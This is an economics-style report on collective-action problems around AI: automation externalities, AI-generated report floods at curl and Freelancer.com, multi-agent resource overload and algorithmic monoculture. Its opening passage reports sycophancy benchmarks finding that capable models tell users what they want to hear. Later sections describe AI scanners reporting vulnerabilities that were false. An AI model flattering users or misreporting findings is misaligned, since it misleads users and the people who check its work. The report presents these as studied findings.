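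Some of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined gave such warnings. The sycophancy test showed that more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, which the general ability scores had not shown. More recently, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after a warning from its internal tests. The test results contributed to that decision, though other factors may have influenced it too.

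Selective reporting could still ruin a test like this. Suppose the test catches a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time, and a developer runs it three times independently, under slightly different conditions. If any failure counts, the three runs catch 66 per cent of dangerous models. If the developer may report whichever run it likes, the test catches a dangerous model only when the model fails all three runs, which happens less than 3 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. The same rule would matter more for safety tests, because a discarded result may be the only warning that a model is dangerous.

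## Automation by competing firms

Many firms want AI models to save on wages, and this can cause a collective problem even if the models work perfectly. Workers are also customers, so if firms replace workers faster than those workers find other jobs, sales may fall for all firms.

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model this problem in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026). In their model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only a fraction of the resulting loss in spending. Its rivals bear the rest.

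### What one automated task costs

Suppose five supermarket chains serve a region where their employees also shop. Each chain has 1,000 tasks, and either a worker or an AI system can do each one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
| c | Cost of using AI for the task | 0.3 |
| s | Saving from automation, w − c | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of workers' income that they spend at these firms | 0.5 |
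| η | Share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.3 |
| ℓ | Spending lost per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | 0.35 |
| N | Number of firms | 5 |
| k | How steeply the cost of adapting to AI rises | 1 |

None of these values is an estimate, and k = 1 and N = 5 in particular are simply choices for the example.

When a chain automates a task, it saves 0.7. The displaced worker then spends 0.35 less at the five chains, which share this loss equally. The chain that automated loses 0.07, and its four rivals together lose 0.28, which is an externality.

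Automation also gets harder, because adapting the next task costs kα once a chain has automated a share α of its tasks. The chain stops when that cost equals the saving from automating the task minus the chain's own lost sales, at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. In this example, α = 0.7 − 0.07 = 0.63, so each chain automates 63 per cent of its tasks.

If the chains chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss of 0.35 and automate (s − ℓ)/k, or 35 per cent, of tasks. Each chain would automate 350 tasks, gain 0.35 on each after lost sales, and pay 61 in adaptation costs, for a net gain of 61. At the competitive rate of 63 per cent, each chain's net gain is about 220 − 198 = 22, roughly a third as much. Workers' income also falls further under competition, by 44 per cent instead of 25.

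If k were 0.35 or less, both formulas would give complete automation, and the chains would have no reason to regret it. When adapting costs nothing, the firms face a social dilemma only if the lost spending is greater than the saving.

### Why foresight and agreement do not help

A chain's best automation rate does not depend on how much its rivals automate, so a rate of 63 per cent is a dominant strategy. The table compares this rate with the one that is best for all the chains together, showing one chain's profit relative to what it would earn if no chain automated.

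| | Other four automate 35% | Other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| This chain automates 35% | 61 | −17 |
| This chain automates 63% | 100 | 22 |

A chain that held back alone would lose 39 and give its rivals a combined 78. Its managers could understand the whole argument and still be right, from the chain's point of view, to keep automating. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, calls this Marx's idea of coercive competition restated in the language of conventional economics. The argument treats every step as one firm's decision, so unlike the functional explanations that Elster criticised, it does not treat capital as a single actor.

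An agreement would be unstable. Suppose all five chains agree to automate 35 per cent and one then leaves. The other four would do best as a group by automating 42 per cent each, which gains them 44. The chain that left would automate 63 per cent and gain 81, compared with 61 inside the agreement.

In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, firms can sustain restraint by threatening to speed up if a rival does. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work for automation. They argue that rivals cannot easily observe how much a firm has automated, and that retaliation cannot undo an investment already made. These arguments are plausible, but Falk and Tsoukalas's model does not test them because it covers only one period.

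### More competitors and better AI

The gap between the competitive rate and the jointly best rate is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. It grows with the number of firms, N, because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss it causes.

| Firms | Tasks automated | Share of available profit gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 100% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 75% |
| 5 | 63% | 36% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 69.7% | 2% |

A monopolist avoids the problem because it bears the whole loss. This is a weak argument for monopoly, since the model leaves out the harm monopolists do by restricting output to raise prices. A monopolist also considers only its profit, so it automates more than a government that cared about workers' incomes would choose.

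The effect of better AI depends on how it improves. If AI became cheaper and c fell to 0.2, the competitive rate would rise to 73 per cent and the jointly best rate to 45 per cent, leaving the gap at 28 points.

If AI instead produced more than a worker on each task, the gap would widen. A chain that raised its output by 10 per cent while the others' output stayed the same would increase its market share from 20 to about 21.6 per cent. This gives each chain an extra reason to automate, but if all five do it, each still has 20 per cent. Falk and Tsoukalas do not claim that more productive AI makes society poorer overall, since customers also get more for their money.

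### Comparing policies

Falk and Tsoukalas ask which policies would close the gap. The table applies their formulas to the five chains.

| Policy | Rate under competition | Jointly best rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% | 28 |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.3 to 0.6 | 66% | 50% | 16 |
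| Firms give workers all their profits | 58% | 35% | 23 |
| Agreement among four of the five firms | 42% for members | 35% | 7 for members |
| Tax of 0.28 on each automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, makes people better off but doesn't change a chain's decision about whether to automate its next task, because it raises sales by the same amount either way. It could widen the gap in the long run, because higher profits may attract new firms. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because the choice that earns most before a 20 per cent tax still earns most after it.

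Retraining reduces the harm itself. The chains automate slightly more, but more of that automation is now worthwhile for them as a group. Profit-sharing returns some of the lost spending to the shops, but no chain would share profits voluntarily, because each unit of profit it gave away would bring back only 0.1 units in sales.

The automation tax makes each chain pay the 0.28 that its decision costs the others. The government would need to know how much each firm automates, perhaps from payroll and procurement records. A tax in one country could also push automation abroad.

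In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, Santens (2026), a longtime advocate of basic income, accepts the case for the tax but disagrees with the conclusion about basic income. He would let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains, for instance through lower prices or a four-day week at full pay. Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result does not cover every kind of basic income. A payment only to displaced workers would raise η and so narrow the gap.

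### Where the lost wages go

These results hold only if spending falls when firms replace workers. Many economists doubt that it would fall by much. Most published replies respond to a different work, a February 2026 scenario by Citrini Research in which AI causes an economic crisis. Albrecht says in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that basically no economists believe this type of argument. These replies apply to *The AI Layoff Trap* only where it shares the scenario's assumptions.

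One such assumption concerns prices, which must fall in the basic model because automation leaves total output unchanged while spending falls. A pensioner whose income comes from elsewhere could then buy more. Falk and Tsoukalas find that workers and owners both lose, but they measure those losses in money rather than in what it can buy. Still, prices would have to fall a lot to make up for the workers' losses. If prices fell by 10 per cent, workers who had lost 44 per cent of their income could buy about 38 per cent less than before.

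The money that firms save also becomes someone's income. Finviz quotes a commentator named MacDonell, who argues that the income from higher production goes to workers or owners, who spend or invest it. In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz expects the newly rich to create whole new service industries.

Falk and Tsoukalas examine this reply in an extension. If owners spent half their profits at the five chains, the competing chains would automate 58 per cent of their tasks instead of 63. The result would be the same if workers received all the profits and spent half of them there. But owners may spend far less. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a simulation of how rapid AI adoption could affect the economy, assumes they spend 15 per cent of extra capital income. At that rate, the chains would still automate 62 per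 cent.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) partly supports both sides. In its model, positive effects on demand offset most of the loss to exposed workers, but little of the profit from AI turns into consumption because a small group owns most of the shares.

The assumption of a single industry also affects who faces the dilemma. A call-centre worker spends almost nothing on call-centre services. If λ were 0.02 instead of 0.5, the gap between what five call-centre companies choose and what serves their joint interest would be only about 1 percentage point, because the lost spending would hurt shops and landlords instead.

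Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the problem, since layoffs in each industry reduce sales in others. That is right for lost wages, but a model of the whole economy would also have to include the income of AI suppliers and the spending that lower prices make possible. It would also need a central bank because, as MacDonell points out, the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates if demand weakens. It is therefore not clear that a fuller model would show a larger problem.

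### How quickly people find new work

The most important number in the model may be η, the share of lost pay that workers recover. If it reaches 1, spending does not fall and the gap disappears. If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, η exceeds 1 and firms automate too little, because each receives only part of the extra spending it creates.

Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to stay below 1 because workers who lost their jobs in the past had large and lasting falls in earnings. Goldman Sachs found in September 2026 that workers displaced by earlier automation often lost more than other people who lost jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). This evidence covers only displaced workers, but total spending also depends on whether automation raises the pay of others, such as the electricians who wire new data centres.

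Lower wages might also slow automation. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.8, the chains would automate 44 per cent of their tasks, while the best rate for them jointly would be 22 per cent. The gap would narrow from 28 to about 22 percentage points, but the workers who kept their jobs would earn less.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) compares two reasons why displaced workers might be slow to find new jobs. They may crowd the same job market, so each firm's automation makes finding work slightly harder for all of them. Or a firm's automation may erode skills, which makes finding work much harder for that firm's own former workers. Both explanations lead to the same automation rates and the same corrective tax.

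Forecasts differ mainly on whether new work will appear fast enough. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) concludes that the result depends on the balance between displacement and new tasks, not on the technology alone. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, new tasks absorb the displaced labour in the median of 2,000 simulations, but about 14 per cent of the simulations end with demand more than 30 per cent too low. This share depends on the range of values used in the simulations, so it should not be read as a forecast probability.

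The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment (Fortune, 2026), though he thinks the adjustment will be hard. The economist Anton Korinek argues that if developers achieve AGI, the Industrial Revolution will be a poor guide to what follows.

### Automation as a response to weak demand

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) offers a different explanation. In its model, firms automate only when sales are low, because they have to pay a human team even when they have few customers.

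Suppose, with invented figures, that a staffed advice service has a payroll of 60 and earns 1 per customer. An automated version costs 10 to run but earns only 0.5 per customer. With 150 customers, the staffed service makes a profit of 90 and the automated one 65. With 70 customers, the staffed service makes 10 and the automated one 25.

Keeping staff pays for a firm when most other firms do the same, because wages support demand. If most firms automate instead, demand is weak and automation pays. Either situation can last even if wages are fully flexible, so widespread automation could be a coordination failure, which firms might avoid if they were confident that demand would hold up. Once most firms have automated, a small tax on automation may not be enough to reverse the situation.

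The timing of layoffs could help show which model is closer to the truth. In Falk and Tsoukalas's basic formula, the overall level of demand doesn't affect how much firms automate. IBTimes UK reports that past displacement tended to intensify during downturns, and that Goldman Sachs warns that firms facing weak demand may speed up automation again. Its article *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs* reports that the economist Jason Furman fears firms that lay off workers because of AI may not rehire them after a recession. Greater displacement during downturns fits *The Reverse Big Push* better, but managers may simply find layoffs easier to justify in a recession.

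### Employment in 2026

The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. Stanford researchers found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent in relative terms since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 (Fortune, 2026).

A relative decline can occur even while employment is growing. If employment rose by 5 per cent in exposed occupations and by 25 per cent in others, the relative decline would also be 16 per cent. The Stanford researchers also found growth in entry-level work where AI assists people instead of replacing them. Goldman Sachs found weaker hiring in software publishing, advertising and call centres, but only a limited effect on hiring across the economy.

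IBTimes UK reports that employers attributed 120,136 planned US job cuts to AI between January and September 2026, about 21 per cent of all the cuts they announced. The cuts attributed to AI amount to fewer than one for every thousand American workers.

Some of these cuts may have had other causes. Gies College of Business' *The Economics of AI Anxiety* (2026) argues that companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and repeats an executive's remark that AI gave "air cover" for cuts that were already coming. The financial technology company Block laid off nearly half its staff in February 2026, and its co-founder Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would soon make similar changes. Sahm's *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible* (2026) replies that Block is not representative of American businesses.

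The Stanford study and the findings on total employment measure jobs and hiring, so they do not directly test whether workers' lost pay reduces other firms' sales. The absence of general displacement does not refute the model, because Falk and Tsoukalas describe a vulnerability and say that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which they would expect to see the effect.

They suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, starting with customer support, software services and the back offices of financial institutions. Falling profits alone would be weak evidence, since firms that all cut their costs may pass the savings on to customers, as the two kettle shops did when they undercut each other. A better test would be to compare local shops' sales over time in towns where many people had lost jobs to AI with those in similar towns that had kept the jobs.

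## Overload of shared attention and resources

A person who automates writing takes up readers' time, much as a firm that automates a task may leave other firms with fewer customers. AI can produce a job application, a bug report or a scientific paper in minutes, but employers, programmers and peer reviewers have no more time to read them than before.

### Congestion

Congestion occurs when each added use of a shared resource burdens its user little but slows everyone else down, as with the drivers in Braess's paradox. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of ten reports a day. If reports arrive at random and vary in difficulty, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to answer, in days, as 1 ÷ (10 − reports per day).

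| Reports per day | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 2 days |
| 10 or more | Keeps growing |

When the number of reporters rises from eight to nine, the ninth waits one day. The ninth also makes the other eight each wait half a day longer, an externality of four days in total. Because delays grow so quickly near the reviewer's limit, a small increase can overwhelm a reviewer who seemed to be coping.

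### Loss of a signal

Making writing easier can also destroy information. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that doing a task can reveal ability if the task takes able people less effort. Suppose a letter tailored to a particular job takes a skilled programmer 2 dollars' worth of time and an unskilled one 6 dollars' worth, and adds 4 dollars to the expected earnings of either. Only the skilled programmer will write it, so the employer can infer skill from the letter even if its contents are useless. If AI reduces the time needed to almost nothing, both programmers will send a letter and the employer can no longer infer skill from receiving one.

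Letters can stop being a useful signal even when employers receive no more of them than before, and honest letters can still cause congestion. Hiring more people to read applications would relieve the congestion but not restore the signal. The two problems also make each other worse, because an employer who can no longer judge applicants by their letters has to examine each applicant more closely.

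### Job applications on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured both effects on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short digital tasks. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications for them. Each application contained a price and a short written proposal.

An LLM scored every proposal from before ChatGPT's release, and a large sample of later ones, on nine questions. Five of the questions were about how well the proposal was tailored to the job, for instance whether the worker had understood the task, and these counted double. A proposal copied almost word for word from another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The last two rows of the table compare the period before ChatGPT with the months after 26 March 2024.

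| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | About 12 | About 17 |
| Average proposal score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much to a worker as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $26 | $15 |

In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically. Proposals written with it later scored 11.9 on average. Before ChatGPT, the highest-scoring applications had won jobs nearly four times as often as average ones, so each worker had good reason to use the tool. By 2024 a worker's chance of being hired hardly varied with the score.

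Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged only a minute and a half, but the same worker wrote better-tailored proposals when she spent longer. Hired workers who had spent longer were also more likely to finish with a five-star rating. Effort still predicted good work after ChatGPT, but employers cannot see how long a worker spent, and with the automatic tool, proposals that took longer scored lower.

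To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and then removed the written signal entirely. Employers in the simulation could still see each worker's price and characteristics such as reputation and country, but those characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often, and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, partly because more able workers tended to charge more and lost out when employers chose by price.

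These hiring effects come from a simulation. In reality, the signal has weakened but not disappeared. The average winning price fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop, although much else changed in those years. The share of jobs completed barely changed. The model also leaves out any improvement in workers' output from using AI.

In the simulation, employers ended up slightly better off because lower wages made up for worse matches. Workers as a group lost about 4 per cent of their gains from the market, even though writing now took no effort. The least able workers, however, found more work. The result is therefore not Pareto-inferior, and is a social dilemma only for the more able workers, who would prefer that nobody used the tool.

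### The curl bug bounty

The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data between computers, received large numbers of worthless security reports, and then large numbers of good ones. Phones, cars and televisions use curl, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws. According to The Stack, this bounty led to the discovery of about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000.

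AI then made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. LWN, a technology news site, describes how Stenberg tried to stop such reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts, and shaming them in public helped only a little. In January 2026 the team received seven reports within sixteen hours. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* that some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

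The curl project ended its bug bounty on 31 January. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called the decision an attempt to reduce the "terror reporting". In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

The invented reports practically stopped that spring, but the total kept rising. In May, *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) gave a rate of more than one report a day, double that of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. About 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, roughly the share Stenberg saw before AI reports became common. Ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports, and we cannot tell how much of the improvement in quality came from ending them, because AI models were also getting better.

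At that rate, the team received about one real vulnerability a week. For each, it had to confirm the flaw, fix it, identify the affected versions and publish a warning. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work and feared for his colleagues' health.

This later flood causes congestion without a loss of signal, and it has benefits. In September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's AI scanning service to find one of the worst flaws in curl in years, and the team repaired it in October along with 21 others. But many other reports described flaws that appear only under combinations of settings no real user would choose. Finding such a flaw takes the reporter little effort, while the team must investigate every claim.

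The length of a report no longer shows how much work went into it, since AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines whatever the problem. A reproducer, a small program that triggers the reported flaw, has also become easy to make, but it is still useful evidence because the team can run it and see whether the flaw is real.

The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 and found the break a great relief. Paying customers kept their support during the break, but no company signed a new support contract. Stenberg, who describes what followed in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts, concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may also have been free-riding, since every company that uses curl benefits when another pays to maintain it.

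Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report less serious flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess them. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws. Stenberg says the team cannot ignore minor flaws, because someone else would then enter them in the international register of security flaws. In early November, the maintainers were still receiving more reports than they could comfortably handle.

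### Scientific papers

In peer review, unlike bug reporting, the people who submit papers also review them. If every author submits one more paper, every author also has more to review. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and more than 21,500 in 2025. AI writing tools explain only part of this increase, since the field has also grown. It is also unclear whether all authors would prefer a limit, because NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions and so publishes more papers when it receives more.

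arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, restricted one kind of submission in October 2025. Its computer science section would consider review articles, which survey other people's research, and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. arXiv explained that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that most were little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule restores a costly signal, since an author must now get through peer review first. It also moves work from arXiv's volunteer moderators to journals and conferences that are short of reviewers themselves.

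### When more code does not mean more software

A software company can run into the same limit. Suppose its programmers write 10 changes a day and its reviewers can check 12. If AI triples the number of changes to 30, the company can still release only 12 a day, 20 per cent more than before. The other 18 join a queue, unless reviewers start approving changes they have not read properly. A manager who rewards programmers for the number of changes they write would consider this a great success, because that number has tripled.

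But a company that writes far more code without releasing much more software does not necessarily have a review problem. Its programmers may be splitting the same work into smaller changes, or it may be waiting for someone to decide what customers want. Longer waits for review would suggest a bottleneck there, especially if releases increased when the company added reviewers. More releases alone would not show a benefit, since people may not use the extra software.

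### Can AI do the reviewing?

If AI can write the reports and the code, it may also be able to check them. The curl developers already use AI tools to supplement human review of proposed changes, and Stenberg says they would accept worse code without the tools. Other AI scanners led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months.

AI has been less reliable at deciding which faults matter. In May, a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but after several hours' work the team accepted only one. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service reported another 45. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts:

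| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the advice in the last report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Still, the scanner had found a real fault in 41 of the 45 cases, and the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Some of the suggested fixes were nearly right, but more often a person had to work one out. The team had not yet fixed eleven of the faults when Stenberg wrote.

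Even an imperfect AI filter could save time. If a filter passed 90 per cent of real vulnerabilities and 20 per cent of everything else, it would cut 45 reports, 5 of them real, to about 12 or 13, though it would reject one real vulnerability in ten. Reporters could save the team just as much work by running the same filter themselves and dropping whatever failed. But if they reworded failed reports until the filter passed them, it would lose much of its value, as tailored proposals did on Freelancer.com.

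Some peer reviewers already have AI write their reviews. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about a fifth of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference were entirely AI-generated. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the company's software and does not show whether those reviews were any worse.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) argues that people who each sensibly stop checking AI's work can together lower the standards they all rely on, as in a prisoner's dilemma. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) describes a related loop in which the quickest way for people under pressure to produce to fix an AI's mistake is often to use more AI, which leaves them with less practice at finding mistakes themselves. Society's ability to check AI is partly a public good, so each person has too little reason to maintain it.

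In Meng's model, people also judge the danger by how often they have seen failures. If someone estimates the yearly risk at 10 per cent and lowers that estimate by a fifth after every year without a failure, her estimate will be about 3 per cent after five such years, even if the true risk has risen because people check less. Both arguments are theoretical. Curl's experience so far fits them only loosely, because its maintainers kept checking even though it took up their time.

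### Seven agents and a limited resource

AI agents may also compete directly for something scarce, such as a wireless channel that several hospital devices share. The physicist Neil Johnson simulated this in March 2026 with seven agents. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used small, old language models such as GPT-2, because cheap devices may have to run without an internet connection. Between one and six agents could use the resource at once. Each round worked as follows:

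1. Each agent's model received the number of agents that had tried to use the resource in recent rounds and forecast the next number.
2. Separate software, which knew the capacity, calculated from this forecast how likely demand was to fit.
3. "Followers" tended to try when the forecast was favourable, and "anti-followers" tended to do the opposite.
4. An agent gained a point if it tried and demand fitted, or if it held back and demand was too high. Otherwise it lost a point.

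Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. The simplest had identical agents that did not learn. The others added different models, learning from results, or both, and the last also let agents form groups with others of similar disposition. He ran each of the three versions with different models 20 times for 500 rounds and calculated the results of the other two mathematically.

The results depended on capacity per agent. When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest version had the fewest overloads. When it had room for more than about 60 per cent, the two most sophisticated versions had almost no overloads. With room for only one agent, the most sophisticated version overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds.

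Johnson attributes this to the size of the groups. The agents usually settled into three followers, three anti-followers and one loner. When one group tried to use the resource and the other held back, demand was three or four, which is within a capacity of four but exceeds a capacity of two. Forming groups still reduced overload when capacity was scarce, because it prevented all seven agents from moving together.

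The agents in the simplest version do not forecast anything. Each one tries to use the resource with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, which has the advantage that demand matches capacity on average. Seven such agents overload the resource in about 26 per cent of rounds when there is room for one, and in about 36 per cent when there is room for five. The most sophisticated agents keep demand at three or four even when there is room for more, so they avoid overload at a capacity of five partly by leaving one or two places empty.

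The scoring also makes it hard to call the result a social dilemma. With room for one agent, the followers in the most sophisticated version won 84 per cent of the time. They could have won by using the resource in no more than 8.5 per cent of rounds, so most of their points came from holding back while others overloaded it. Overload is an externality here because it harms the hospital in the example but does not lower the followers' scores.

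Johnson acknowledges that the agents had only two choices and that he programmed the grouping from outside, so real devices might not form groups. He did not test very large populations or physical devices. He also discloses that he co-founded a firm that advises on AI deployment, though it did not fund the study.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) describes an earlier test with more capable models, in which three or four agents competed for one or two places and were told the capacity. Larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Agents that tried at random, with a probability matched to the capacity, would have overloaded it in 26 to 31 per cent.

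However, random agents of that kind try less often than agents that care only about their own points would. With three agents and one place, self-interested agents are in equilibrium when each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to try, and they overload the resource half the time. The smaller models did only a little worse than that. The larger models' result needs another explanation, and Mori and Johnson suggest that agents that reason alike from the same history tend to try at the same moment. They caution that they did not control for every difference between the runs, so model size may not be the cause.

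## Many deployers relying on the same models

AI agents that reason alike can all try to use the same scarce resource at once. Employers that judge applicants alike can compete for the same people and overlook the same others. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop.

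### Two employers and one outstanding applicant

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even if nothing unusual happens to it. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human reviewer or an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than either reviewer, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

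In this invented example, one applicant is outstanding and several others are ordinary. Each human reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of recognising her ability, and the algorithm has an 80 per cent chance. A reviewer or algorithm that fails to do so ranks her last. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses its own reviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
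| This firm uses its own reviewer | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Using the algorithm is a dominant strategy. It raises a firm's chance of hiring her from 42 to 56 per cent if the other firm keeps its own reviewers, and from 36 to 40 per cent if the other firm also uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore use it, and each has a 40 per cent chance of hiring her. This is a social dilemma, because each would have had a 42 per cent chance if both had kept their own reviewers.

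The loss comes from ordinary errors. Two independent reviewers both miss her only 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). When the firms share the algorithm, they both miss her whenever it does, which is 20 per cent of the time. The firms would do best together if only one of them used the algorithm, since they would then both miss her only 8 per cent of the time. But the firm that kept its reviewer would have just a 36 per cent chance of hiring her, so it would switch to the algorithm too.

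With these reviewers, the dilemma exists only if the algorithm has a 75 to 84 per cent chance of recognising her. Below 75 per cent, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own reviewer. Above 84 per cent, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a more general result that depends on two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is better, on average, than the second person on that list, so a firm that hires second gains from having its own ranking. The second is that a firm hiring second does better if the first firm's ranking was less accurate, because a less accurate rival more often leaves good people available. If both conditions hold, then for reviewers of any given accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though this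 leaves them jointly worse off.

Some standard models of ranking do not meet these conditions, and in one of them sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The losses can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms' hires are worth about 4 per cent less than if both had used human reviewers. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, with the algorithm corresponding to the new road.

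### Three kinds of harm

A shared algorithm can do harm in other ways too, and different people bear the cost.

| Harm | Who loses | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse decisions on average | The employers | Separate judgments would have selected better people |
| The same person rejected everywhere | That person | More repeated rejections than chance and real ability can explain |
| Simultaneous failure | Everyone who depends on the model | One fault affects many organisations at once |

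These harms can occur separately. If the algorithm in the example recognised the outstanding applicant 90 per cent of the time, the firms would make better decisions by sharing it. But whenever it missed her, neither firm would hire her.

### Repeated rejection

The best evidence on repeated rejection comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by having them play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics's algorithms were ordinary statistical classifiers, not language models. They recommended against 41.8 per cent of applications, and employers typically rejected those applicants without further review.

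Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended against 4 per cent for all ten. If each application had carried an independent 41.8 per cent risk of a negative recommendation, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because some applicants suit fewer jobs than others. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated everyone applying for every position, at least one algorithm recommended each person. This is a weak test of ability, however, because there were 1,746 positions.

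Two features of the system made repeated rejection more likely. Forty-two of the algorithms served more than one company, so an applicant who failed one of them at one company would also fail at the others that used it. The system also stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could therefore be judged on that result by several employers, even if each employer had its own algorithm.

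For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier study of 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison supports their argument, but the fictitious applicants probably differed less in ability than real ones do.

Repeated rejection is an externality, because an employer that buys a popular screening tool does not bear the harm to applicants who lose chances elsewhere. If people deserve more than one real chance, it can also be a case of an efficient procedure undermining values, even though the employers may have no objection to it.

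### Whether different models make different mistakes

Employers could try to avoid these problems by buying models from different developers. This works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

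| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed on their errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. On HELM, two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may simply tend to choose wrong answers that are nearly right.

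Newer models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 92 per cent of the time, would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The three models' majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than one model alone.

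Adding weaker models made the errors more independent but did not always improve the result. A panel of six leading models and five small ones scored 91.5 per cent on the same cases, lower than the three leading models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the larger panel scored slightly higher.

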